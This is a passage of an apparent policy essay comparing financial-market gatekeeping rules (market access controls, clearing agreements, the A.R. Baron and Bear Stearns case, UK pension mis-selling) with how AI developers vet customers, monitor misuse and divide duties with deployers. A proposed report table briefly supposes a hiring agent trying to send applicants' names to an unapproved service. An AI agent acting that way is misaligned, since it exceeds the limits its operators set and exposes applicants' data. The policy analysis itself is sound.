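The EU also lets a firm lend its market access to a client if the firm applies its own controls. EU law calls this "direct electronic access", and the definition reproduced in *Direct Electronic Access (DEA)* includes sponsored access. Under *Direct Electronic Access*, a chapter of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the firm must run automatic checks on each client's orders and monitor them in real time. Before accepting a client, it must also examine the matters listed in *Due diligence assessment of prospective DEA clients*, from the same regulation, including who owns the client, what strategies it plans to use, and what controls it has. *Suitability checks and controls of DEA provider* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, confirmed that firms must do all this even for clients that are not authorized investment firms in the EU.

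Exchanges also have duties under Article 48 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets. They must be able to stop one direct-access client's orders without stopping the broker's other orders, and they must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. Giving a second organization the power to shut off a faulty system is useful when the first firm's staff keep it running while they look for the fault, as happened at Knight.

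Small investors in India increasingly wanted to trade with algorithms, often ones sold by software vendors that connect to a broker's systems. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from India's securities regulator, SEBI, leaves these vendors unregulated and treats each one as the agent of the broker it connects to. The broker must handle all complaints about the vendor.

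| Firm | Main duties under India's rules |
|---|---|
| Algorithm vendor | Gets onto an exchange's approved list; if users cannot see how its algorithm works, registers as a research analyst and keeps a detailed report on it |
| Broker | Checks the vendor; gets the exchange's permission for each algorithm and each change to it; identifies the vendor and customer behind each connection; watches for prohibited use |
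| Exchange | Sets the criteria for vendors; tests algorithms; watches their orders; can shut off a single algorithm |

Every order from an algorithm carries an identifier issued by the exchange, which lets the exchange shut off one algorithm while the rest keep trading. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs trade above a certain speed, and a notice from the broker Angel One gives the threshold as 10 orders per second on each exchange or market segment. According to the same notice, vendors' algorithms must run on the broker's server, while investors who write their own may run them elsewhere.

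Brokers and vendors were slow to prepare. The rules were due to start in August 2025, but SEBI (2025) extended the deadline in stages, and the rules have applied to all brokers only since April 1, 2026. By November there were concerns about the lighter treatment of "tech-savvy" investors who write their own programs. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that India's National Stock Exchange warned brokers and vendors against putting ordinary customers in this category. Brokers must get a signed statement from each tech-savvy client that the client is eligible and gives up the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. The penalty is ₹5,000 for each missing statement, capped at ₹100,000 (roughly $1,000), so a broker pays nothing extra after the first 20. The rules therefore give firms a reason to put customers in the wrong category,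 though the warning does not establish how common this is.

### Developers as gatekeepers

A developer that runs its model on its own servers has more control than a broker that offered naked access, because every request passes through its systems. The developer can choose its customers, look for signs of misuse, block particular requests and close accounts.

Some developers also reserve certain abilities for customers they have vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. It has since widened access through two products, Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to the public, with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations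 that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. When Anthropic released an earlier version of Fable in June 2026, it sent some requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them.

Like a broker under the market access rule, the developer decides who gets access and sets limits that customers cannot loosen. The main difference is that developers choose most of these controls themselves. Even the EU's AI Act does not specifically require them to cut off a product such as a biased hiring agent.

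The developer usually knows less than the deployer about the person using the product. Suppose a software company sells a security assistant to hospitals and other organizations, and someone uses it to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network. The developer sees a request from the software company's account, but the hospital can check whether the person works in its security department and has permission to test the network.

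The work could be divided as it is under the exception in the market access rule. The developer would keep the basic limits and the ability to cut off access. By written contract, it could have the software company or the hospital verify users and investigate suspicious ones. The developer would then have to send that company or hospital the warnings it needs and check that it was doing the work.

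But the exception works only between registered brokers, which regulators can examine and punish if they neglect their part. Most companies that build on AI models have no equivalent status. India's approach to algorithm vendors fits them better, since it makes the regulated broker answer for an unregulated vendor. A similar rule for AI would give developers a strong reason to be careful about their customers, but it could also lead them to turn away small software companies that are expensive to check.

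Identifiers would help here as well. If a software company serves a thousand organizations through one account with a developer, the developer may hesitate to close that account because of a single bad user. India's exchanges avoid this problem by tagging each algorithm, and the EU requires exchanges to be able to stop a single client. The software company could attach to each request a code that distinguishes its customers without naming them. The developer could then block one customer and ask the software company to investigate.

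None of this would help much if the developer's controls had gaps like Knight's. Knight checked orders on the way into its router but not on the way out. A developer that screens requests but not the model's answers would make much the same mistake. Its staff could miss the gap, as Knight's did, if they only confirm that the existing safeguards work, which is one reason to have outsiders test them. Another is that the developer has less to lose from a bad check than Knight did, unless the law makes it pay for the harm. Knight bore most of the cost of its error, while the harm from a misused model would fall largely on people who have no connection with the developer.

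### Can a developer recognize harmful use?

Someone could object that a computer can check an order's size against a limit, but can't easily tell whether a request to find flaws in software comes from the company that wrote the software or from someone who plans to attack it.

This is a real difference, but the market access rule does not depend on numbers alone. Manipulation and insider trading are also hard to recognize from a single order, since they depend on what the trader knows or intends. The SEC lets brokers look for them after the trade, within whatever time the circumstances warrant, instead of requiring brokers to detect them before the order goes out.

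Even the numerical checks involve some judgment. Brokers complained that it was hard to decide when one order duplicates another, and the SEC let them consider the customer's usual behavior, so a high-speed trader could send more similar-looking orders than an ordinary investor. Knight's orders might have passed many checks on individual price and size. The clearest sign of trouble was that the router was sending orders for far more shares than customers had requested.

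A developer could divide its checks in the same way. Before the model answers a request, the developer can check whether the account is authorized to use a sensitive ability, whether it has exceeded its usage limits, and whether the request clearly belongs to a prohibited category. Afterwards, the developer can look for patterns across many requests, such as an account requesting the parts of an attack one at a time.

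Checking afterwards works better in finance than in AI. Authorities can still take back the profits if a broker discovers insider trading a week later, but closing an account will not undo the help a model has given someone to make a dangerous pathogen. For the most dangerous abilities, a developer therefore has to do more before its model answers, even though the developer may not be able to tell good requests from bad ones.

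Vetting is a way around this problem because the developer looks into the organization once and then has less need to guess the purpose of every request, so it makes sense to offer one model with two sets of safeguards. However, an independent security researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company does, and an approved organization can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Vetted accounts still need monitoring, arguably more than others, because they have access to more dangerous abilities.

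Controlling access is much less useful when a product does harm without anyone misusing it. The employer with the biased hiring agent has a legitimate account, and none of its requests looks suspicious. A law that relied on developers to control access would do little to prevent this kind of harm.

### Open-weight models

These controls all depend on the developer's servers, so none of them works once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. The user can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

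Every order on a US exchange has to come through a registered broker, so there is always a firm to make responsible for checking it. Alternative trading systems let some customers connect without a broker of their own, so the SEC made the system's operator, itself a broker, responsible for checking their orders. When an open-weight model runs on a private computer, there may be no comparable firm to make responsible.

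Some control over open-weight models remains possible because many users would rather rent computing power than buy it, and a company that hosts a model for them could screen customers and close accounts much as a developer does. But users could avoid that company by moving to a less careful host or running the model themselves. The SEC applied the same rule to all brokers partly to stop customers from shopping around for a less careful one, but nobody can impose a uniform rule on copies of a model that are already in circulation.

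Open-weight models also limit what developers can achieve by controlling access to their own models. If a freely available model is just as good at finding software flaws, an attacker who fails Anthropic's vetting can use that one instead. As long as the best open-weight models are weaker, vetting still gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The developer of an open-weight model can control access only until it publishes the weights. It can test for dangerous abilities before then, but it cannot recall the model if the tests missed something. Some proposals would also put duties on deployers of open-weight models, though these would be hard to enforce against someone running a model at home.

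## Contracts that divide duties between two firms serving one customer

Many small brokers in the United States take customers' orders but have a larger firm hold the money and shares and keep the records. The small firm is called the introducing broker, and the larger one is called the clearing broker, or "carrying firm" in FINRA's rules. A contract divides the work between them. AI developers also use contracts to divide responsibility with the companies that build on their models, but the developer usually writes those contracts, and no regulator has to approve them.

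### How two brokers share a customer

Suppose the customer buying 25 shares of XYZ has an account with a small introducing broker. That broker opens the account, deals with the customer and takes the order. A clearing broker settles the trade, holds the shares and cash, and lends the customer money if the account allows borrowing. Apex Clearing's *Carrying Agreements* (2024), a notice for customers of the brokers it serves, lists much the same services.

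The clearing broker takes a financial risk on these purchases. The SEC's *Release No. 7718* (1999) explains that the clearing broker commits to pay for the shares before the customer has paid. If the customer never pays, the clearing broker has to sell the shares, perhaps at a loss. It can take the loss out of the customer's other holdings or, if the contract allows, collect it from the introducing broker. The clearing broker therefore has good reason to watch unpaid trades, mainly to protect itself.

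The introducing broker knows what its customers asked for, but the clearing broker usually doesn't. It does little more than send them confirmations and statements, and the agreements normally let it follow the introducing broker's instructions without inquiry. But it has the records of every account, so it can notice when one broker's customers keep refusing to pay. It may also hear from customers who find a trade on their statement that they never ordered.

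### What Rule 4311 requires

FINRA's *4311. Carrying Agreements* requires the contract to state which firm is responsible for each of nine tasks: opening accounts, accepting orders, sending them to the market, executing them, extending credit, moving money and securities, sending confirmations, keeping records, and monitoring accounts.

The clearing broker is also always responsible for safeguarding customers' money and securities and for preparing and sending their account statements. It can let the introducing broker handle the statements only if FINRA agrees in writing beforehand. This is a sensible precaution because a dishonest broker that wrote its own customers' statements could hide what it had done with their money.

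FINRA must approve the contract and any material change to it, such as a new division of tasks or liability, before either takes effect. A clearing broker can reuse an approved standard form with other US brokers, but it must still notify FINRA at least 10 business days before it starts carrying a new broker's accounts. It must also investigate the new broker, which may include reviewing its finances, business model and disciplinary history. The rule describes the purpose of this investigation as assessing the risk to the clearing broker, not to the public.

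When one introducing broker obtains clearing services for another, the contract must bind every broker in the chain. The brokers must also keep their accounts so that FINRA and the clearing broker can tell which broker each account belongs to.

The rule also requires each firm to give the other any data it has that the other needs for its tasks. Customers must receive written notice of which firm is responsible for what. A clearing broker that receives a written complaint about the introducing broker must promptly forward it to that broker and that broker's regulator, and tell the customer it has done so.

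The clearing broker must also offer exception reports, which identify unusual activity, such as an account with many canceled trades. It gives the introducing broker a list of available reports when the contract starts and every year after, and the introducing broker must request the ones it needs in writing. By July 1 each year, the clearing broker must write to the introducing broker's chief executive and chief compliance officer, with a copy to the regulator, listing the reports offered, requested and supplied.

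According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-26*, Rule 4311 is based on two older rules, the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 382 and the NASD's Rule 3230. Both gained their provisions on complaints and exception reports in 1999. NASD's *Notice to Members 99-57* (1999) explains that many complaints at a clearing broker could be an early warning of fraud, but that the regulator might learn of them late if the introducing broker was slow to report them.

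John Ramsey, a lawyer at the NASD's regulatory arm, explained the reason for the report list in InvestmentNews' *BACK-OFFICE RISK ON FRONT BURNER*. After a fraud, the clearing broker could say that nobody had asked for a report, and the introducing broker could say that nobody had offered one. A yearly letter to the chief executive makes both excuses hard to use. The NASD added that an introducing broker that didn't request the reports it needed would also breach its own duty to supervise.

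### A.R. Baron and Bear Stearns

The 1999 changes owed much to publicity about A.R. Baron, a New York broker that sold shares in small companies and controlled the market in them. According to the SEC's order, its salespeople drove up prices with fraudulent, high-pressure tactics, and usually could not sell a customer's shares unless they had another customer to buy them. They also bought shares for customers without permission. If a customer objected, they pressed the customer to accept the trade, or canceled it and put the shares in somebody else's account.

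The unauthorized trades also hid how weak Baron was. A broker must keep a minimum amount of liquid assets, called net capital, or stop doing business. Baron's own holdings counted little toward net capital because they were hard to sell, so it moved them into customers' accounts to make it look as though it had sold them for cash. It often did this near the end of the day and took the shares back the next morning. While Bear Stearns was its clearing broker, customers failed to pay for over 80% of purchases made after 3:45 p.m.

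Bear Stearns' clearing business took on Baron in July 1995. Baron's previous clearing broker had dropped it after eight weeks because of unpaid trades and signs that Baron was hiding shares in other people's accounts. Richard Harriton, the president of the clearing business, accepted Baron against the advice of other managers. He limited its customers' unpaid trades to $12 million at a time and required it to keep at least $5 million on deposit.

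Within two months, Bear Stearns' staff had seen the classic signs of unauthorized trading. In the first three months, they received more than 50 complaints about Baron's salespeople, who numbered only a dozen for most of that year. Harriton assigned a manager to analyze Baron's unpaid trades every day, and the manager also found signs of unauthorized trades.

In September, Baron put $2.3 million of shares into the account of a customer, Diaward Steel Works, which had not ordered them. To get Diaward to pay, the salesman sent it forged Bear Stearns confirmation slips showing that he had already sold the shares at a profit. Diaward sent the forgeries to Bear Stearns, and Harriton had seen them by September 28. That day, Bear Stearns told Baron to sell about $1 million of other securities that Diaward owned outright to cover the loss on the unordered shares. This left $118.41 in the account.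 If Baron had taken the loss, it would have had to close, and Bear Stearns would have faced substantial losses.

In another case, Baron admitted in writing that a customer had not authorized a $720,000 purchase and asked Bear Stearns to reverse it. Bear Stearns refused and kept about $40,000 it had raised by selling the customer's other securities.

By then Bear Stearns was doing far more than clearing Baron's trades. It decided which ones could go through, based on its own exposure, and over one week in October it rejected at least 30 that Baron had already accepted from customers, and nobody told the customers. It also had Baron's finance chief call customers to confirm large purchases while its own staff listened. On October 11, three of those customers denied knowing about trades from the day before. Bear Stearns stopped clearing for Baron that day, and Baron had to shut down.

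In November, Bear Stearns took Baron back. Customers kept complaining about unauthorized trades, and Bear Stearns kept referring them to Baron. In March 1996 Harriton's deputy pointed out that Bear Stearns had recovered its earlier loss and had no economic reason to continue, but Harriton extended the arrangement indefinitely. After the SEC issued an emergency order against Baron's fraud in May, Bear Stearns lent Baron another $1.5 million, but Baron collapsed within weeks.

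The SEC found that Bear Stearns was a cause of Baron's fraud, had aided Baron's net capital violations and had itself broken rules on credit and record-keeping. Bear Stearns staff had thrown away original complaints and other documents. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreeing to pay a $5 million penalty and $30 million into a fund for customers, and to hire an independent consultant appointed by the SEC. The SEC (1999) also charged Harriton with fraud, alleging that he had arranged to profit personally from shares in companies Baron planned to take public. He contested the charges.

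### Why the contract did not protect Bear Stearns

When one customer complained, Bear Stearns' chief compliance officer replied that Baron was responsible for executing trades. The contract may well have said so, but the SEC had stated in 1982, when it approved changes to Rule 382, that no contract between an introducing and a clearing broker could relieve either of its duties under securities law. Making Baron responsible for taking orders therefore could not entitle Bear Stearns to sell a customer's property to pay for a trade that Bear Stearns knew, or was reckless in not knowing, the customer had never authorized.

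A contract can assign a task to one firm, but it does not excuse the other firm for knowingly helping misconduct continue. The SEC's Bear Stearns order is less clear about how much help makes a firm liable. Most of its fraud findings concern unusual acts, such as seizing customers' securities. On net capital, however, the SEC treated continuing to clear Baron's trades as substantial assistance once Bear Stearns knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that Baron had too little capital. That finding goes further than the fraud findings because clearing was the ordinary service Bear Stearns sold. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning.

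In a 2018 request for comment, FINRA described Rule 4311 as letting firms divide functions without exposing either to liability for the other's. This is consistent with the Baron case if a clearing broker's liability depends on what it knows and does. Moss Gilmore Law's *Liability of Clearing Firms* similarly says that courts consistently refused to hold clearing brokers liable for routine work, but might do so if a clearing broker went beyond it or pressed the introducing broker to act wrongly.

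Baron's victims had mixed results when they pursued Bear Stearns themselves. A New York judge dismissed one investor suit, ruling that the firm had done only back-office work. The Los Angeles Times' *Bear Stearns Ordered to Pay $1-Million Fine* reports that an arbitration panel later found that Bear Stearns had knowingly aided the fraud and awarded punitive damages to a couple who had lost more than $800,000. Bear Stearns said it would try to overturn the award.

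### Would wider liability drive clearing brokers away?

Clearing brokers strongly opposed any wider liability. "All we do is the paperwork," William Behrens, chief executive of the clearing firm Ernst & Co., told InvestmentNews. He expected lawyers to pursue clearing brokers because the fraudulent firms were often too small to collect from, and he thought small clearing firms would probably have to leave the business. Bellwoar (1999), in *Bar Baron at the Gate*, reports the industry's warning that clearing brokers would abandon the market. Small introducing brokers would suffer most because they are least able to process their own trades. Bellwoar still favored wider liability, treating clearing brokers as gatekeepers, meaning firms that can prevent a fraud by refusing to serve the people behind it.

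The number of clearing firms did fall, from about 130 in the early 1990s to about 16 in 2009, according to InvestmentNews' *HURT BY FALLING PROFITS, FIRMS PRESSURED TO COMBINE* (2009). The article attributes the pressure to combine to thin margins and the cost of technology and compliance. Thin margins make the warning more believable, since a business that has them cannot absorb many lawsuits, but they do not settle the argument. The decline also makes a refusal more serious for a small broker, which has fewer firms left to ask.

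Liability that depends on knowledge avoids much of this problem, since a clearing broker with no sign of fraud would owe nothing extra. But it gives firms a reason not to look for fraud. The SEC can partly counter this by acting against a firm that "should have known" it was contributing to a violation. Rule 4311 also helps, because it requires a clearing broker to forward complaints whether or not it wants to investigate them.

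Passing on information isn't enough if the other firm ignores it. Singer, in *Securities Industry Commentator*, quotes an SEC decision about Aegis Capital, a broker that failed to file required reports of suspicious activity despite alerts from its clearing firm.

### What AI developers' contracts say

Developers' standard terms give most of the responsibility for a finished product to the customer, the software company or other organization that buys access to the model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It must warn its own users that outputs may contain false statements, and it is responsible for all activity under its account. If someone sues Anthropic over the customer's data, or over a use that broke Anthropic's rules, the customer must defend the case and pay any damages.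 Anthropic gives customers similar protection against intellectual-property claims. Otherwise, neither side's liability to the other can exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs. The customer must also cover OpenAI against claims related to any application the customer builds, even if the application followed OpenAI's rules. The version that the US government approved for its own purchases (OpenAI, 2026) still makes the customer responsible for its end users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for overseeing an agent and for what it does. xAI's enterprise terms (2025) also make the customer responsible for each end user.

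Giving the customer much of this work is reasonable, since the customer knows what its product is for. But the developers' terms lack most of the safeguards in Rule 4311. Anthropic can generally change its terms by posting the new version 30 days ahead, while a clearing broker needs FINRA's approval to change how the two firms divide their duties. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to suspend customers for misuse, but neither contract obliges the developer to look for it. No clause requires anyone to tell a job applicant which company is responsible for what.

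The promise to cover the developer's losses also protects the developer less than it seems to. A rejected applicant never signed the contract, so the contract cannot stop the applicant from suing the developer. The promise only determines which company should pay in the end, and a small software company may not have the money. Behrens had the same worry about clearing brokers.

### What developers tell their customers about misuse

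OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies building on its models, describes how OpenAI sorts GPT-5 requests by risk. If a customer repeatedly exceeds a high threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it ends the customer's access to the model.

OpenAI also lets customers attach a code to each request to show which user it came from. The OpenAI guide recommends these codes but does not require them. Customers that use them can have warnings about a particular user sent straight to the team that investigates misuse. They also have a strong practical reason to use them, because OpenAI's documentation on cybersecurity safeguards says that suspicious activity can lead to a temporary loss of access for the whole organization if it has no user codes, but for only the affected user if it does. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*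 adds that the codes let OpenAI give customers more useful feedback about violations.

In its terms, Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension. The clauses on safety and accounts do not require it to send regular usage reports or earlier warnings of misuse, though it may send some anyway.

A developer may also have little to report if another company sells access to its model. Under Anthropic's (2024) terms for sales through Google's cloud, Anthropic received data such as the volume of a customer's usage, but not the content. Only whoever held the records could have reported in detail, which is a reason to bind every company in the chain, as Rule 4311 does.

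### An exception-report list for AI

Existing warnings mostly concern use that breaks the developer's own rules. A list modeled on Rule 4311 could cover more, and customers would know in advance what they could ask for.

| Report | What it would contain | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | Requests that the developer blocked or marked as suspicious, by type and user code | The maker of a security assistant finds one user probing many hospitals' networks |
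| Unusual usage | Sudden increases in volume, or requests unrelated to the product | A bank discovers that someone has stolen its password |
| Agent activity | Attempted payments, messages and tool use outside the limits the customer set | The maker of a hiring agent learns that it tried to send applicants' names to an unapproved service |
| Model changes and known faults | New versions, and relevant faults that the developer or its other customers have found | The maker of the hiring agent tests it again |
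| Complaints | Complaints about the customer's product that reached the developer | The customer investigates a problem that its own users had not reported |

The developer would offer the list of reports when the contract began and update it every year, and the customer would have to state in writing which reports it wanted. The developer would not have to write every report itself. It could supply data and software so that the customer could produce its own, as the NASD let clearing brokers do for introducing brokers.

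None of these reports would reliably reveal the hiring agent's bias, because the developer doesn't know who got an interview. That evidence would have to come from the software company. The written agreement that Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires could require each company to report to the other.

A small software company might request every report but not read them, just as Aegis apparently ignored its clearing firm's alerts. The yearly letter to the chief executive would at least make this harder to excuse. The letter would work better if a regulator also received a copy and could ask why the company had turned down a report it clearly needed.

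Sending complaints to a regulator may require changing the contracts. Anthropic's terms treat a customer's inputs and outputs as confidential and generally allow disclosure to outsiders only when the law requires it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement is more flexible, allowing the company to share information about abusive content after suspending a customer if this is reasonably necessary to protect others. Rule 4311 avoids the problem by requiring the contract to authorize and direct the clearing broker to forward complaints. An AI law could require a similar clause, provided that the law named the authority to receive the complaints and limited how much personal data they included.

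Sending the regulator a copy of a complaint matters most when the company that receives the complaint is the one behaving badly. Bear Stearns referred complaints back to Baron for about a year, and Baron had no intention of acting on them.

### When a developer knows about misconduct

Suppose the software company learns that its hiring agent marks down women with career gaps, but keeps selling it. If the developer only processes the agent's requests and has seen no sign of the problem, its position is much like that of a clearing broker doing routine work. If a manager at the developer reads several complaints, has staff confirm the fault, and renews the contract because the software company is a large customer, the developer's conduct is closer to that of Bear Stearns. It would be closer still if the developer helped hide the fault from employers.

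An automated flag should not count as this kind of knowledge. Harriton had Diaward's letter, the forged slips and daily reports from his own staff, while a flag may be one of many false alarms. A fair rule for AI might apply once someone responsible at the developer has credible evidence about a particular customer. The developer would then have to ask questions and, if the answers were poor, limit or end the customer's access. Harriton told Baron's president to settle the dispute with Diaward, but he never asked whether the slips were forged.

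The legal side of the comparison is weaker. Both brokers had duties under securities law that their contract could not remove, but US law gives the developer of a general-purpose model few specific duties toward job applicants. A rule that contracts cannot remove legal duties does little where the law imposes none, so legislators would first have to decide what a developer must do when it learns that a customer's product is causing harm.

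Cutting off the software company would also achieve less than cutting off Baron, which could not find another clearing broker and had to stop trading. The software company could move its hiring agent to another developer's model or an open-weight one, and the next supplier might not know about the complaints unless the first developer had reported them to an authority.

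## Duties of those who make a product and those who sell it

A company that designs pensions may rely on an independent adviser to decide who should buy one and never learn why the adviser thought it suitable, whereas a clearing broker at least keeps records of the customer's account. In 1988 Britain put pension companies and independent advisers under separate self-regulatory organisations (SROs), just as a new kind of pension was going on sale. Firms later had to compensate more than a million people for bad advice. EU and UK rules now require the maker to tell the seller whom a product is for, and the seller to tell the maker who is buying it. This method would also suit many AI products.

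### Two regulators for one product

The Financial Services Act 1986, which took effect in April 1988, required every investment firm to answer to a regulator. *The Impact of Regulation on the UK Retail Pensions Market* (Slattery, 2008) describes a structure in which the government delegated its powers to the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), which authorized self-regulatory organizations (SROs) to write and enforce detailed rules. Insurers, which made the pensions, joined the Life Assurance and Unit Trust Regulatory Organisation (LAUTRO). Independent advisers joined the Financial Intermediaries, Managers and Brokers Regulatory Association (FIMBRA). The SIB regulated some firms directly, including banks and building societies.

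The division between LAUTRO and FIMBRA only partly separated making from selling. Under a rule called polarization, a seller had to be either an independent adviser who considered the whole market or a representative of a single company. The representatives worked for LAUTRO's members, so LAUTRO oversaw the makers and many of the sellers, while FIMBRA oversaw independent advisers selling the same pensions. Every seller had to know the customer, give "best advice" and recommend only suitable products. FIMBRA thought nobody could define best advice exactly.

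### How firms sold the wrong pensions

The new personal pensions went on sale in July 1988. A buyer's pension depended on how the investments performed and how much the insurer charged. Personal pensions suited many people who had no pension at work, but millions of employees already belonged to occupational schemes, which typically promised a pension based on salary and length of service. An employee who left such a scheme usually gave up the employer's contributions. Salespeople nevertheless persuaded hundreds of thousands of people to leave or decline to join their employer's scheme, or to move savings out of a former employer's scheme.

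Sellers usually worked on commission, so an adviser earned nothing for telling an employee to keep their existing pension. In a parliamentary debate in March 1994, recorded in Hansard's *Private Pensions*, the opposition spokesman Donald Dewar said that commission commonly took half of the first year's payments. Another member of Parliament in the debate described insurers hiring redundant miners to get the names of others.

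Customers had trouble finding out what they were paying. If an insurer had signed an industry agreement that capped commissions, the adviser only had to tell the customer that the commission was within the cap. The Office of Fair Trading objected to the cap as price fixing, and LAUTRO dropped the agreement from January 1990. Dewar said commissions then went up, because there is no real competition when customers don't know what they are being charged. Sellers did not have to disclose commissions and charges in full until January 1995.

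The government had encouraged people to buy the new pensions. In early 1988 it spent £1.2 million on advertisements that showed people escaping from straitjackets and chains, and it offered a 2% bonus to those who left the state earnings-related pension. The bonus had little to do with occupational schemes, but the government had also given employees the right to opt out of those. Critics had warned that salespeople on commission would talk employees into leaving good schemes. The government responded by linking the new pensions to the new investor-protection rules, but the pensions were ready long before the regulators.

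### Why regulators found out late

An insurer knew how much money was arriving from occupational schemes, whoever had arranged the transfers. Standard Life had 75,000 transfers on its books, 60,000 of them from independent advisers. That number might have made someone suspicious, but it could not show that a particular employee had made a mistake by transferring. Showing that required comparing the employee's old scheme with the new pension, and any such comparison was in the adviser's files. LAUTRO oversaw the insurer, but FIMBRA oversaw the advisers who held those files.

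Standard Life's own sales operation had arranged the other 15,000 transfers. LAUTRO was responsible for both the insurer and the seller in those cases, so divided oversight can't explain them. By Slattery's account, the regulators still took about four years to discover the problem. LAUTRO and FIMBRA were both new, with staff to train and rules that kept changing, and FIMBRA was always short of money because most of its members were small. LAUTRO did warn its members in 1990 that few advertisements explained who should not leave the state scheme, but Dewar said most members ignored the warning.

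According to Hansard (1994), the SIB found widespread rule-breaking at firms it regulated directly, and then asked the accountants KPMG to examine pension transfers at SRO members. The sample covered 10 LAUTRO firms, 43 FIMBRA firms and eight from a third SRO, IMRO, which regulated investment managers. The Independent's *Nine in ten pension deals 'suspect'* reports that KPMG judged only 9% of the 735 client files satisfactory. Before the regulators issued new guidance on transfers, the failure rate was 95% at LAUTRO firms and 89% at FIMBRA and IMRO firms.

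KPMG interviewed neither customers nor advisers, and pointed out that a poor file does not prove poor advice. FIMBRA's chief executive told The Independent he had a "gut feeling" that as few as 3% of the people affected would need compensation. This was far too low. In the second phase of the review that followed, firms had offered compensation in about 244,000 of the first 301,000 cases they assessed, according to Compliance Monitor's *Pensions review update*. The people in these cases had asked for a review, so they had probably received worse advice than most.

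The review covered sales from April 29, 1988 to June 30, 1994, according to the Scottish Public Pensions Agency's *The Pensions Review 1994*. Firms missed the first deadline, in December 1996, by a wide margin, and an association of independent advisers caused further delay by suing the regulators, unsuccessfully. Professional Pensions' *FSA issues £12bn compensation* puts the final bill at £11.8 billion for 1.7 million people, while Professional Adviser's *Pension holders repaid £11.5bn* gives £11.5 billion for 1.1 million. The 1.7 million may include people whose cases firms reviewed without finding a loss. Administration cost about another £2 billion.

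Much of this money came from policyholders rather than the firms' owners. Slattery reports that companies such as Prudential took 90% of their compensation payments from the fund they ran for policyholders, so customers who had done nothing wrong paid for the salespeople's bad advice.

### One regulator for makers and sellers

In July 1994 the Personal Investment Authority (PIA), a new SRO, took over from LAUTRO and FIMBRA. It made salespeople pass an examination and published each company's lapse rate, the share of customers who stopped paying into their policies. A high rate suggested that a company was selling people products they did not need or could not afford. The insurer had to supply the figures, but they came from payment records, so they did not depend on a seller admitting to bad advice. But they would have missed many of the worst cases, because a customer who moves a lump sum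 out of an old scheme may have no further payments to stop.

The PIA did not last long either. Some of the largest insurers had wanted direct regulation by a public body from the start, and the slow review damaged the PIA's reputation. In May 1997 the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, told Parliament that splitting responsibility between the SIB and the SROs was inefficient, confused investors and left it unclear who was accountable (Hansard, 1997). He replaced them with one statutory regulator, soon named the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had taken over fully by December 2001. The FSA also took over the supervision of banks, building societies and insurers (official notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, 2000).

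### How much of the harm came from the division

Divided oversight probably did more to delay discovery and compensation than to cause the bad advice. The files were about as poor under every regulator, and the SIB said that the banks and building societies it oversaw without an SRO were equally bad. Commission is a better explanation, but comparing regulators cannot prove it, because most sellers under each of them depended on commission. Government policy helps explain the scale of the problem, because it created a large new market before anyone was ready to police it.

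Patricia Hewitt, the Treasury minister in charge of the review in 1998, gave a similar account, saying that one of the main reasons the system failed was that firms ignored the rules (Hansard, 1998). She blamed some of the delay in starting the review on the SIB having to design it while the SROs had to carry it out. Hewitt had a political interest in criticizing a system built by her opponents, but even on her account, the damaging split was between the SIB and the SROs below it. There is much less evidence about the split between LAUTRO and FIMBRA.

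Mis-selling also continued after the SROs were gone. Under the FSA, banks and other firms sold payment protection insurance, which covers a borrower's repayments after illness or job loss, to many people who did not need it or could not claim on it. Insurance Times' *FSA chairman slams “ineffective” approach to regulation* reports that compensation for this came to about £3.5 billion in roughly the year and a half from January 2011. Later, advisers persuaded members of British Steel's pension scheme to transfer out of it, much as others had done with the miners. The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner found that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, had not been "sufficiently robust, proactive, or timely". A single regulator can require both the maker's totals and the seller's files, but it still has to request and combine them.

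### Product governance

Since January 2018, the EU's MiFID II has required a firm that designs an investment product to define a target market, meaning the kinds of customer whose needs, knowledge, finances and risk tolerance the product suits. The firm must also identify any group that should not have the product. Before the launch, it has to consider how the product would perform in bad conditions and whether the charges make sense for the target market. It then tells sellers who the product is for and how to sell it.

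The seller must understand the product, work out which of its customers belong in the target market, and send the maker information on sales. Guidelines from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, allow occasional sales outside the target market if the seller can justify them. The seller should always tell the maker about sales to customers in a group that should not have the product. The maker must regularly review whether the product still suits the target market and is reaching it. If not, the maker must change the product or the way it is sold.

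The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. In July 2023 it added the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Duty applies a similar approach to products that MiFID II does not cover, including personal pensions. Each firm is responsible for its own part, and a maker does not have to police its sellers.

If such rules had applied in 1988, insurers would have had to state in writing that a personal pension was unsuitable for most people whose employer would contribute to a better one. Independent advisers would have had to report sales to such people, and Standard Life would have found it hard to overlook 60,000 transfers when reviewing its product. But advisers who were already breaking the suitability rules might not have reported honestly. The rules also don't solve the problem of how sellers are paid, which the UK addressed in 2013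 by banning commission on most investment advice.

Regulators' published reviews suggest that information passes more reliably from makers to sellers than from sellers to makers. In 2021 the FCA reported that asset managers had trouble getting useful information from distributors about the people buying their funds. In 2024 it examined insurance and again found many makers and sellers falling short. Such reviews mostly check whether firms follow the required procedures, so they are weak evidence on whether customers get more suitable products, and it is hard to say how much mis-selling the rules have prevented.

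### The same steps for a hiring agent

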